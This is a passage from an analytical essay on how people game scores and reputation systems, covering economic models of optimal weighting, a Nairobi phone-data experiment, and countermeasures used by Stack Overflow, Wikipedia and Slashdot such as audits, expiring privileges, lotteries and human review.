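The institution sees only the actual score, x, and hands out influence, y, by a straight-line rule:

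y = βx + β₀

The weight β is the extra influence that one more point brings, and β₀ is a constant that is the same for everybody. People know the rule and respond to it by choosing

x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The formula follows if the cost of pushing a score away from its natural level grows with the square of the distance. One more point always brings β in influence, but each point costs more than the last, so a person stops when the next point would cost as much as it brings. That happens at a distance of mβγ.

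The institution wants each person's influence, y, to match their merit, η, and its loss is the average of (y − η)². The model leaves out luck, so the score would reveal merit perfectly if nobody gamed it.

### Why uneven gaming does the damage

Suppose Lena's natural level is 10 and Omar's is 8. If each of them adds 5 points by gaming, they score 15 and 13, and the institution can recover their natural levels by subtracting 5 from everybody through the constant. If only Omar games the score, Lena scores 10 and Omar scores 13, so Omar comes first. Subtracting the average gain of 2.5 from both scores leaves them in the wrong order, and the institution cannot correct this because it cannot tell how much of Omar's 13 is his natural level.

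Gaming therefore destroys information only when some people do more of it than others, but it still wastes effort when everyone does it equally. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which uses a similar model, notes that people may spend a lot of effort on gaming even though predictions stay accurate.

### A worked case

Substituting the response into the rule gives the gap between influence and merit:

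y − η = β₀ − (1 − β)η + mβ²γ

Measure merit and gaming ability from their averages, in units that give each a variance of 1, and suppose the two are unrelated. The best constant cancels the average amount of gaming, and the loss is

(1 − β)² + m²β⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too weakly to real differences in merit. The second is the loss from influence that people win by gaming. It grows with the fourth power of β because a higher weight makes people game more and gives each gamed point more influence, so the influence won by gaming grows with β², and the loss squares that influence.

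| Rule | Weight if m = 1 | Loss if m = 1 | Weight if m = 4 | Loss if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use the weight that fitted before anyone gamed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Use the weight that fits the scores it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Choose the best weight in advance and keep it | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

A naive institution studies the scores before anything depends on them, finds that one extra point of score goes with one extra point of merit, and sets β to 1. People then start gaming the score. If m is 1, the loss is 1, the same as if the institution ignored the score and gave everybody the same influence. If m is 4, using the score produces 16 times the loss of ignoring it.

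The institution may notice that something has gone wrong, check the merit of a sample of people, and fit the weight again. The weight that fits scores produced under β is

1 / (1 + m²β²)

With m at 1, the first correction takes the weight from 1 to 0.5. People then game less, the scores become more informative, and the next correction raises the weight to 0.8. Further corrections move it to 0.61, then 0.73, and it gradually settles at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point.

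The institution can do better by choosing a weight of 0.59 at the start. Compared with the fixed point, the loss due to responding too weakly rises from 0.10 to 0.17, but the loss due to gaming falls from 0.22 to 0.12.

When m is 4, an institution that always refits to its latest scores never reaches the fixed-point weight of 0.34. Each correction overshoots, so the weight ends up alternating between about 0.93 and 0.07, and the loss between about 12 and 0.87. The same kind of alternation happens whenever m is above 2.

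Most of the improvement in the table comes from taking gaming into account at all. Choosing the weight in advance then reduces the remaining loss by only 6 to 9 per cent. When merit and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the fixed point, however easy the score is to manipulate, so an institution whose rule has settled would need to cut the weight by about a fifth at most.

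The gain can be much larger if the people who game most have the least merit. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this may be true of online sellers, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In one extreme case of this kind, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the score, while the best rule chosen in advance is almost perfect.

### A bigger prize has the same effect as an easier score

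The same response formula holds if m measures how much people value the influence on offer, so quadrupling that value has the same effect as quadrupling m. If m starts at 1, quadrupling it lowers the best weight from 0.59 to 0.28. Even at that lower weight, gaming accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 26 per cent.

A site does not always control how much its points are worth, since employers or investors may start to value them. The model implies that the site should then let each point count for less in its own decisions. That would not remove the outside reward, but it would limit how much influence on the site people could gain by pursuing it.

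The best weight depends on m times the spread in gaming ability, divided by the spread in merit. The same amount of gaming therefore does more harm when candidates are nearly equal in merit. A count that separates experts from beginners quite well may be almost useless for choosing among a dozen experts.

### Why the best rule looks like a mistake afterwards

Suppose the institution with m at 1 announces a weight of 0.59, and people respond to it. If the institution then compares the new scores with merit, it finds that the best-fitting weight is 0.74. The low weight has reduced gaming, so each point is now stronger evidence of merit than the rule assumes. An analyst would report that the institution was giving the scores too little weight. That would be correct for the scores already collected, where using 0.74 would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26.

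But if the institution always refits the weight after seeing the scores, people will learn to expect this and game accordingly, and the weight will settle at 0.68 with a loss of 0.32. The institution gains 0.03 once and then loses 0.03 in every later round. It can get the benefit of the lower weight only if people believe it won't refit, so it has to commit to the rule. Stack Overflow's willingness to revise its thresholds would make it harder for people to believe that it would keep a deliberately low weight.

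An institution with many competitors can do little to reduce gaming on its own. Frankel and Kartik give the example of colleges that use the same admissions test. If one small college among hundreds gives the test less weight, applicants will prepare for it just as hard, because the other colleges still count it in full. In the worked case, a college that lowers its weight alone from 0.68 to 0.59 raises its loss from 0.32 to 0.33. If all the colleges had agreed on 0.59, each could cut its loss to 0.26 by switching to 0.74. Competition therefore pushes them all towards the fixed point, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that government policy or collusion could make admissions more accurate. Investors who use GitHub stars are in much the same position, since no single investor can make buying stars unprofitable.

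A large platform that sets its own rules has more power over how much manipulation occurs. Frankel and Kartik argue that Google should give easily manipulated features of web pages less weight in its rankings than it would if it took the current amount of manipulation as given.

### A field test with phones in Kenya

Most institutions can observe several things about a person, some easier to fake than others. Frankel and Kartik expect that the institution should then make the largest cut to the weight of whatever is easiest to manipulate. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

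The researchers were interested in digital lenders, which use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. According to a Bloomberg report they quote, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, worked out the rule and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people weekly.

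The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change it. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the user as, for example, a high earner.

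The researchers compared two ways of making these guesses. The standard rule was a LASSO regression, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and it assumed that people would behave as they had in the control weeks. The robust rule used measurements of how hard it was to manipulate behaviour to predict how people would respond to any set of weights, then chose the weights that would work best after that response. For each challenge, the researchers also randomly chose whether to show participants the formula.

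The researchers estimated that increasing outgoing calls took about 14 times as much effort as increasing outgoing texts by the same amount. The standard rule for guessing income deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and added about 0.6 cents for each call made. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by 73 per cent and on calls by 13 per cent. It also counted evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

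The table gives the typical error in the payment (the root mean squared error) across all the traits that the app guessed.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the formula made the standard rule 23 per cent less accurate. Switching to the robust rule and publishing that formula reduced accuracy by only 9.3 per cent. With both formulas public, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was $3.68 with the standard rule and $3.48 with the robust rule, a difference well within the range of chance.

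The advantage is probably smaller for a typical trait. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in an online appendix that they chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough on them, which favours traits where manipulation matters more. The phone data were also weak predictors to begin with. Ten behaviours together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so paying everybody the same amount would have been about as accurate as either rule for that trait. The experiment is better evidence about how much damage gaming does than about whether phone records are worth using.

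The study also supports the idea that differences between people cause the damage. Its estimates suggest that somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change a behaviour as somebody at the 10th. Without the unexplained part of these differences, the model predicted the rules' performance no better than one that assumed nobody would change their behaviour.

Participants who could not see the formula often guessed wrong. Their behaviour moved in the direction it rewarded only 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent when they could see it. But they had only a week for each challenge and small sums to win, so secrecy may work less well against someone like the SIM-card fraudster, who had months and a much larger prize.

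In the researchers' simulations, dropping every measure that people can easily manipulate did worse than reducing the weights, because it threw away useful information. Repeatedly refitting the rule also did badly. In a simulation with three behaviours, the refitted rule kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake, much like the worked case with m at 4.

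A site that cannot run such an experiment could ask people how easy each measure is to fake. The researchers surveyed 13 experts and 158 online workers, whose estimates of the cost of faking each measure had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But even these rough estimates reduced the predicted error of a public rule for predicting income from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. They made almost no difference to a rule for predicting intelligence. Market prices are another possible source, such as the prices merchants charge for GitHub stars.

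### Rules that are not straight lines

All these rules are linear, meaning they add or subtract a fixed amount for each point. Frankel and Kartik chose linear rules because they are simple and easy to compare, but they say in 2020 slides that nonlinear rules can typically do better. Many sites already use thresholds, which are nonlinear.

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study institutions that must make yes-or-no decisions about people. In their model, a person decides whether to take on the burden of complying with what the institution wants, and the institution sees a score that is usually higher for people who comply. If cheating is impossible, the best rule is always a single cut-off, but it may reward the people below it. An institution that cares only about classifying people correctly can sometimes do so by discouraging everybody from complying, because people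 who all behave the same way are easy to classify. The problem disappears for some other aims, such as when the institution requires a minimum share of the people it rewards to have complied.

Suppose people in the model can also cheat, which is easier than complying but imitates it imperfectly. For a broad class of scores, the best rule has either one cut-off or two. A rule with two may reward only people in a middle band, because this can make cheating less worthwhile and separate the cheats from the people who comply.

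Wikipedia could withhold extended confirmed status from accounts that reach 500 edits unusually fast, since administrators block these accounts more often than others. But the rule would also penalise honest fast editors, and people who game the count would soon learn to slow down. A rule that rewards only a middle range of activity helps only if staying in that range is harder for cheats than for everyone else.

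### When the effort is worth having

In Frankel and Kartik's main model, everything people do to raise their scores is waste. But some people raise their scores by doing better work, and Frankel and Kartik say an institution that values this effort should increase the weight, perhaps above the fixed point. The same applies if gaming ability is useful. For example, a talent for preparing for tests may also help a student at university. With m at 1, the best weight exceeds the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the institution is looking for.

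*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, some of them useful. Each action raises one or more of the things the evaluator can observe, and the evaluator combines these into a score. The evaluator wants a scoring rule that leads the person to choose the useful actions.

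Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 marks to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating on it is the best choice. If both count equally, studying earns 4 marks and either kind of cheating earns 3. Studying remains the best choice unless one mark has at least twice the weight of the other.

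Now suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 marks. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 marks on the test and 2.5 on the homework, which is more than an hour of study adds to either. No weighting of the two marks can then make study the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can get the effort it wants unless people can improve what it observes by moving some of that effort to unwanted actions. They also prove that if any rule works that never penalizes a person for doing better on every measure, then a weighted sum of the measures works too.

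Doubling both weights makes no difference to this student, who has a fixed number of hours and uses them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model therefore helps an institution decide how to balance several measures, while Frankel and Kartik's helps it decide how much should depend on those measures in total. Assuming fixed hours is less suitable for thresholds, because members may stop once they have earned the privilege. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that people do enough to have a reasonably high probability of passing, and it accounts for the possibility that they misunderstand the rule.

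Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review site that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food improves both numbers. Combining the two measures gives the owner more reason to improve the food. GitHub could similarly count a project's stars together with the packages that depend on it, since better software should attract both.

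Combining several measures works only while faking all of them takes more effort than earning them honestly. Tea's spammers already created dependents by script. If they could also have bought stars cheaply, faking a high score would have been easier than writing useful software, however Tea weighted stars and dependents.

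## Audits, limits, randomness and human judgement

A site that cannot fix its count by changing the weights has to make cheating riskier, make its powers less useful to cheats, or rely on something besides the count. These measures all burden honest members, and people learn to game most of them.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose somebody can gain G points by cheating, and the site catches cheats with probability p. A cheat whom the site catches loses those points and pays an extra penalty, F. On average, cheating brings (1 − p) × G − p × F, so it stops paying once

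F > G × (1 − p) / p

If cheating gains 100 points and the site catches one cheat in five, the penalty on top of losing the gain must exceed 400 points for cheating to lose points on average. If the site catches three in five, a penalty above about 67 points is enough.

If a site only takes back the faked points, F is zero and cheating is worthwhile unless the site catches everyone. Stack Overflow sometimes deletes accounts, but it often just cancels the votes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the probable cheaters in their sample had lost points between five and seven times on average, and one had lost them 78 times. Many were still active. Some of these losses probably had innocent causes, but the formula predicts repeated losses when F is close to zero.

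The penalty must also take something the cheat values. A week-old account with 100 faked points has nothing else to lose, and its owner can open another. The effort of preparing the next account deters this person only if it outweighs the expected gain of (1 − p) × G, which is 80 points in the first example and 40 in the second.

When a site sometimes punishes honest members by mistake, it needs a larger penalty to deter cheating. Suppose cheating gains a member 80 points, and the site catches 20 per cent of cheats but also punishes 5 per cent of honest members. The penalty then has to exceed 80 / (0.20 − 0.05), or 533 points, before cheating becomes the worse choice, and honest members lose about 27 points each on average. If the site catches 60 per cent of cheats and makes mistakes at the same rate, the penalty only has to exceed 145 points, and honest members lose about 7. Better detection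 therefore harms honest members less than harsher punishment does, but it takes more work.

### Tests hidden among the reviews

Stack Overflow awards badges for reviewing other members' posts and edits, and some reviewers habitually approved everything, so the site mixed tests into the review queues. According to an FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, some tests are posts the site has already deleted as terrible, and others are posts with many upvotes and no downvotes. The site hides the vote count and the author's identity so that reviewers can't recognise a test at a glance. For suggested edits, a program creates tests by inserting random words that look plausible but make no sense.

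Reviewers who fail a test see a warning, and repeated failures, especially close together, can lead to a suspension of a few days or longer. Waiting for repeated failures protects careful reviewers. Suppose half the tests call for a rejection and the site suspends anyone who fails at least three of ten tests. A reviewer who approves everything then has a 95 per cent chance of suspension. A careful reviewer who fails one test in twenty, through a slip or because the test itself is wrong, has about a 1 per cent chance.

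Some of the tests are wrong because the site chooses them automatically, partly by votes. If a bad question has attracted upvotes, the "correct" response may be to approve it, so the audit penalizes reviewers who notice the crowd's error. Moderators can lift a suspension caused by a faulty test. A proposal by moderators on Meta Stack Exchange would let them choose unmistakable examples rather than relying on automatic selection, and another would make suspended reviewers repeat their training before they return.

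Honest reviewers have complained about the tests since 2012. One opened the dialog for closing a question, just to read other people's reasons, and immediately failed the test. Another had passed hundreds of reviews and wanted to know when the tests would end. A third found them so condescending that he stopped reviewing. These are a few comments under an FAQ, so they don't show how many good reviewers the site lost.

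Reviewers can also spot many tests by opening the post. The FAQ argues that anyone who does so has already looked closely, as the site wants. That seems right for people who read the post, but a badge hunter could check only whether it still exists, answer the tests correctly and approve the rest. The FAQ asks members to report anyone who seems to pass every test while reviewing badly.

Another weakness is that the tests for edits use nonsense, while people who want points submit correct but trivial edits. A reviewer could therefore pass every test and still approve every trivial edit. Only moderators and staff can see the full results, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests have improved reviewing.

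### Powers that run out

A threshold that members pass only once rewards a burst of effort, because the count stops mattering to them afterwards. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues found in *Steering User Behavior with Badges* that Stack Overflow members became more active as they approached a badge.

*The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) showed that part of this burst is a statistical illusion. Suppose a member answers questions on one day in three, at random. They can earn a badge for answering only on a day when they answer. If researchers line up many such members by the day they earned the badge and average their activity, the average peaks on that day even though nobody changed pace.

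Hoernle and colleagues modelled each member's usual rate of activity and allowed for some members to depart from it. About 5 to 30 per cent of those who earned a badge seemed to respond to it, as did fewer than 10 per cent of those who crossed a reputation threshold. Many of those who responded became much more active before reaching the badge or threshold, then almost stopped. The study did not look for cheating, but someone who wanted only the privilege would behave the same way.

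A site can make a quick burst of activity less worthwhile by letting the privilege it earns expire. If Wikipedia required another 500 edits every year, someone gaming the count with half-minute edits would spend about 20 hours over five years instead of 4. Most active editors would renew without noticing, but people who took a year off for illness or a new baby would lose their access. An annual deadline would also lead to a burst of padding each year, which a script could do.

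It may be better to renew a power according to how the member has used it. Stack Overflow hopes eventually to give full voting rights to newcomers who use their limited free votes well. This lets newcomers take part from the start and limits the damage a bad voter can do. But it is hard to decide what counts as using votes well. If it means agreeing with other voters, newcomers will learn to copy them.

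The technology news site Slashdot went further and made moderation a temporary job. Its founder describes how this came about in *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999). At first, about 25 people he had picked could raise or lower the scores of comments. When they could no longer keep up, he added 400 members who had written highly rated comments, but several dozen of them abused the power so quickly that he revoked it. Evidently, people who wrote good comments did not always moderate well.

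He then opened the job to almost any regular reader but kept each person's share small. Every half hour, the software gave tokens to some of the eligible readers, and those who collected enough became moderators. Each moderator received five points, which expired after three days, and each point could move one comment up or down by one. CmdrTaco wanted people to use the points quickly so they would not save them for a story they had strong opinions about. Moderators also could not post in a discussion they had moderated.

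To be eligible, a reader needed karma of at least zero and an account that was not among the newest few thousand. The software excluded both the heaviest and the occasional readers, so reloading the page all day did not help. Someone with many accounts could still collect several turns, but only by keeping every account active and in good standing, and each turn gave only a few points.

Slashdot limited the count as well. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables* lists the default limits in Slashdot's software as 50 for karma and 5 for a comment's score. Someone with 50 karma has nothing to gain from another vote. According to Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, the site also showed members a word, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", instead of their karma number. The caps lose information, since a comment that six people liked can end up with the same score as one that sixty liked.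 That hardly matters for choosing which comments to show, but it would matter for choosing the best one.

### Uncertain weights

A site can also make the reward hard to predict. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if civil service candidates did not know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this is a good idea. One of their examples is the *U.S. News* law-school ranking, which published its weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

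In one model, an employer wants an employee to balance two tasks, but only the employee knows which task is easier for them. If employees know how much each task counts towards their pay, no set of linear pay schemes gets both those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both. The employer can do better by publishing two schemes, each favouring a different task, and choosing between them at random, so that employees don't know which will apply.

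Suppose a member of a site has ten hours and can either write 1.2 answers or check one edit in an hour. If each counts for 6 points, writing only answers earns 72 and checking only edits earns 60, so the member writes only answers. Now suppose the site announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide whether answers count for 10 points and edits for 2, or the reverse. Writing only answers then earns either 120 or 24, which still averages 72. Doing about five and a half of each earns about 65 whichever way the coin falls. A cautious member may therefore do both, accepting a lower average to avoid the gamble.

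Uncertain weights only work on people who dislike risk. Somebody who doesn't mind it will keep writing only answers. Ederer and colleagues also show that known weights are better if the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier, or gains little from balanced effort. Uncertain weights do best when employees only slightly prefer one task and the employer measures both accurately.

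People dislike the added risk, so an employer has to pay them more to accept it. A site with volunteers can't offer extra pay, and some of them may leave. A fully secret rule probably hurts newcomers most, because established members can compare notes about what seems to get rewarded. *Building less-flawed metrics* adds that secrecy wears off as people see who receives rewards, so it works best for a measure that is used once and then replaced, like an exam paper.

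### Lotteries above a bar

The decision itself can also be random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two groups of equal size. People who deserve a power have a score of 2 and the others have a score of 1, but anyone with a 1 can fake a 2 by giving up something worth half as much as the power. If the site accepts everyone with a 2, all the others fake it, and half of the site's decisions are wrong. If it rejects everyone, half are still wrong.

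Now suppose the site accepts everybody who has a 2 and a random half of those who have a 1. Faking a 2 would raise a person's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 per cent, but that gain exactly equals the effort of faking, so nobody has a reason to fake. The site now decides correctly 75 per cent of the time.

It would do equally well by rejecting everybody with a 1 and giving the power to half of those with a 2, chosen by lot. This kind of lottery above a minimum score suits moderation powers, where admitting a bad candidate may do more harm than making a good one wait.

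In general, if faking costs a share c of what the power is worth, the best lottery in this example is right (1 + c)/2 of the time. It is right 95 per cent of the time when c is nine-tenths, but only 55 per cent when c is one-tenth. Lotteries therefore do little against scripts, which make faking inexpensive. The formula also assumes a single draw. If a faked score stays valid for later draws, a cheat can fake it once and enter them all, so a repeated lottery needs scores that expire.

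Raising the threshold sometimes works without randomness. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people who score 50 or more are qualified, and three extra points cost as much as the prize is worth. A threshold of 52 keeps out everyone unqualified, but people with 50 or 51 have to pad their scores to get what they already deserve. Honest newcomers have to do the same when a site raises a threshold because of cheats.

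A site may find it hard to keep its promise to use a lottery. Once nobody fakes, the scores reveal exactly who is qualified, and the site would be more accurate if it ignored the draw and admitted everyone who is qualified. Braverman and Garg prove that the site is tempted to ignore the draw whenever a random rule beats every fixed rule in their model, so the benefit of randomness depends on the site keeping its promise. Ederer and colleagues' scheme, however, works just as well if the employer chooses between the two schemes while the employee is working, and at least as well if the employer chooses after seeing the results.

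### The right to know the rule

Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require an institution to treat identical applicants identically, which a lottery doesn't do. Institutions also face a growing demand to explain how they decide, which they can't meet if the formula is secret. Applicants rejected under a secret rule can't show that the institution misapplied it, and outsiders can't check whether officials favour their friends.

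A lottery is easier to defend than secrecy because the site can publish the qualifying threshold and the odds, and even let outsiders watch the draw. Everybody above the threshold has the same chance, but only some are picked. That seems acceptable for a few days of moderating comments, which many people regard as a chore, but harder to accept for a salary or a university place. Uncertain weights can be almost as open, because the site can publish both weighting schemes and explain that a coin toss will choose between them, leaving only the result unknown.

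### Points that confer nothing

Separating recognition from power removes one motive for cheating. A site could keep showing people their upvotes but grant the right to close questions only to members with a good record of judging which questions to close. Codidact set out to do roughly this when it tied abilities to related activity.

It is unclear how much effort a site would lose if its points brought no privileges. More than nine in ten of the members who crossed a reputation threshold in Hoernle and colleagues' data kept to their usual pace, which suggests the loss would be small. But their method detects only changes in pace near the threshold, and the prospect of more privileges might keep someone contributing steadily for years. In a survey of 70 active members, people said that privileges motivated them, while only 24 per cent named badges. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that such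 rewards may keep people engaged without causing a burst of activity.

Separation also does nothing about the value of points elsewhere, as the trade in GitHub stars shows.

Using several measures can give people a reason to attend to work that a single count ignores. A school score based only on reading and arithmetic, for example, gives no credit for art. But *Building less-flawed metrics* notes that adding exams in more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating. Each extra measure also gives newcomers more to understand and the site more to police.

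### People as judges

A person can see that an edit only moves a comma, or that an answer got its votes from a joke. Human judgement therefore addresses failures that no count detects, including luck and popularity, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Reading a random sample saves most of that time. Reading all of an editor's 500 edits at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours, while reading 20 takes 40 minutes. If 400 of the 500 are trivial edits made to pad the count, the sample will include about 16 of them, compared with about 2 for a careful editor whose 500 edits include 50 small corrections. Wikipedia's administrators already revoke status for padding when they notice it, and sampling would also check people nobody had reported.

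The best evidence on how well ordinary members judge comes from Slashdot. It asked other members to mark random moderating decisions as fair or unfair, which Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* describes as letting users "rate the rating". Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* analysed two months of records from 2003, covering about 490,000 comments and 24,000 moderators. The checkers agreed with 92 per cent of the decisions, including 94 per cent of those that raised a comment's score and 77 per cent of those that lowered one. Only about 2 per cent of moderators had more than half of the checks go against them.

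This shows that moderators mostly followed shared norms. It is weaker evidence that they rewarded merit, because the checkers belonged to the same community and could see the moderator's stated reason. A site that removes moderators whose decisions others reject may also remove people with unusual but good judgement.

Moderators tended to leave mistakes uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of the checkers considered a decision unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34 per cent of the time if it had raised the score and 40 per cent if it had lowered it. Moderators also overlooked late comments, rating 59 per cent of the first fifth of comments on a story but only 7 per cent of the last fifth. The gap remained when Lampe and Resnick allowed for length, anonymity and the author's karma, though late comments may simply add less. More than 40 per cent of the comments that reached a score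 of 4 took longer than three hours to get there, by which time the typical discussion was half over.

Appointed judges are easier to hold to account than thousands of volunteers, but they can't handle the volume, as CmdrTaco found with the 25 he appointed at Slashdot. By 2003, paid staff made only 2.4 per cent of the site's decisions. People also try to please whoever judges them. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns of flattery, of employees working to look productive, and of backstabbing when colleagues rate one another for a limited reward.

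Elections give judges a mandate but choose them by counting votes, so popularity and voting rings matter again. Staff can police one election more easily than millions of everyday votes because they can examine all the ballots. Winning an election does not guarantee the community's trust. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a Stack Exchange member who no longer trusted certain elected moderators to represent the community, though that is one person's complaint.

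Appointed and elected judges are probably most useful for cases that automatic rules handle badly, such as appeals against faulty tests, suspected rings and samples of members' work. This leaves their time for hard decisions and gives newcomers whom a rule has treated wrongly somebody to ask.

### Which tool fits which failure

| Failure | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Luck produces many of the highest scores | Discount high scores, and have people judge a sample of the work | Judging takes time |
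| Top scorers differ from the members the site studied | Cap the score, and test top scorers' judgement directly | A cap hides real differences |
| The site raises the count without raising merit | Check merit separately after each change | Merit is slow and costly to check |
| People pad their edits to pass a threshold | Read a random sample, and let the status lapse | Members who take long breaks lose access |
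| Scripts produce whatever earns money | Pay only after human review | Reviewers can collude |
| Rings, extra accounts and bought votes inflate scores | Better detection with a penalty above the break-even point, or trust graphs | Throwaway accounts risk little, and trust graphs disadvantage newcomers |
| Reviewers approve everything to earn badges | Hidden tests | Faulty tests drive away careful reviewers |
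| Popular topics earn more than specialist work | Grant powers for related work | Each power needs its own measure |
| Competitors publish only their best attempt | Publish every score | Competitors may test elsewhere |
| Vote weight grows with popularity | Cap voting power, or hand it out in short turns | Experienced judges get less say |
| Candidates vote against their rivals | Random partition | It discards some honest votes |
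| A valuable score attracts manipulation | Lower the weight on it and keep to that weight | The site responds less to real merit |
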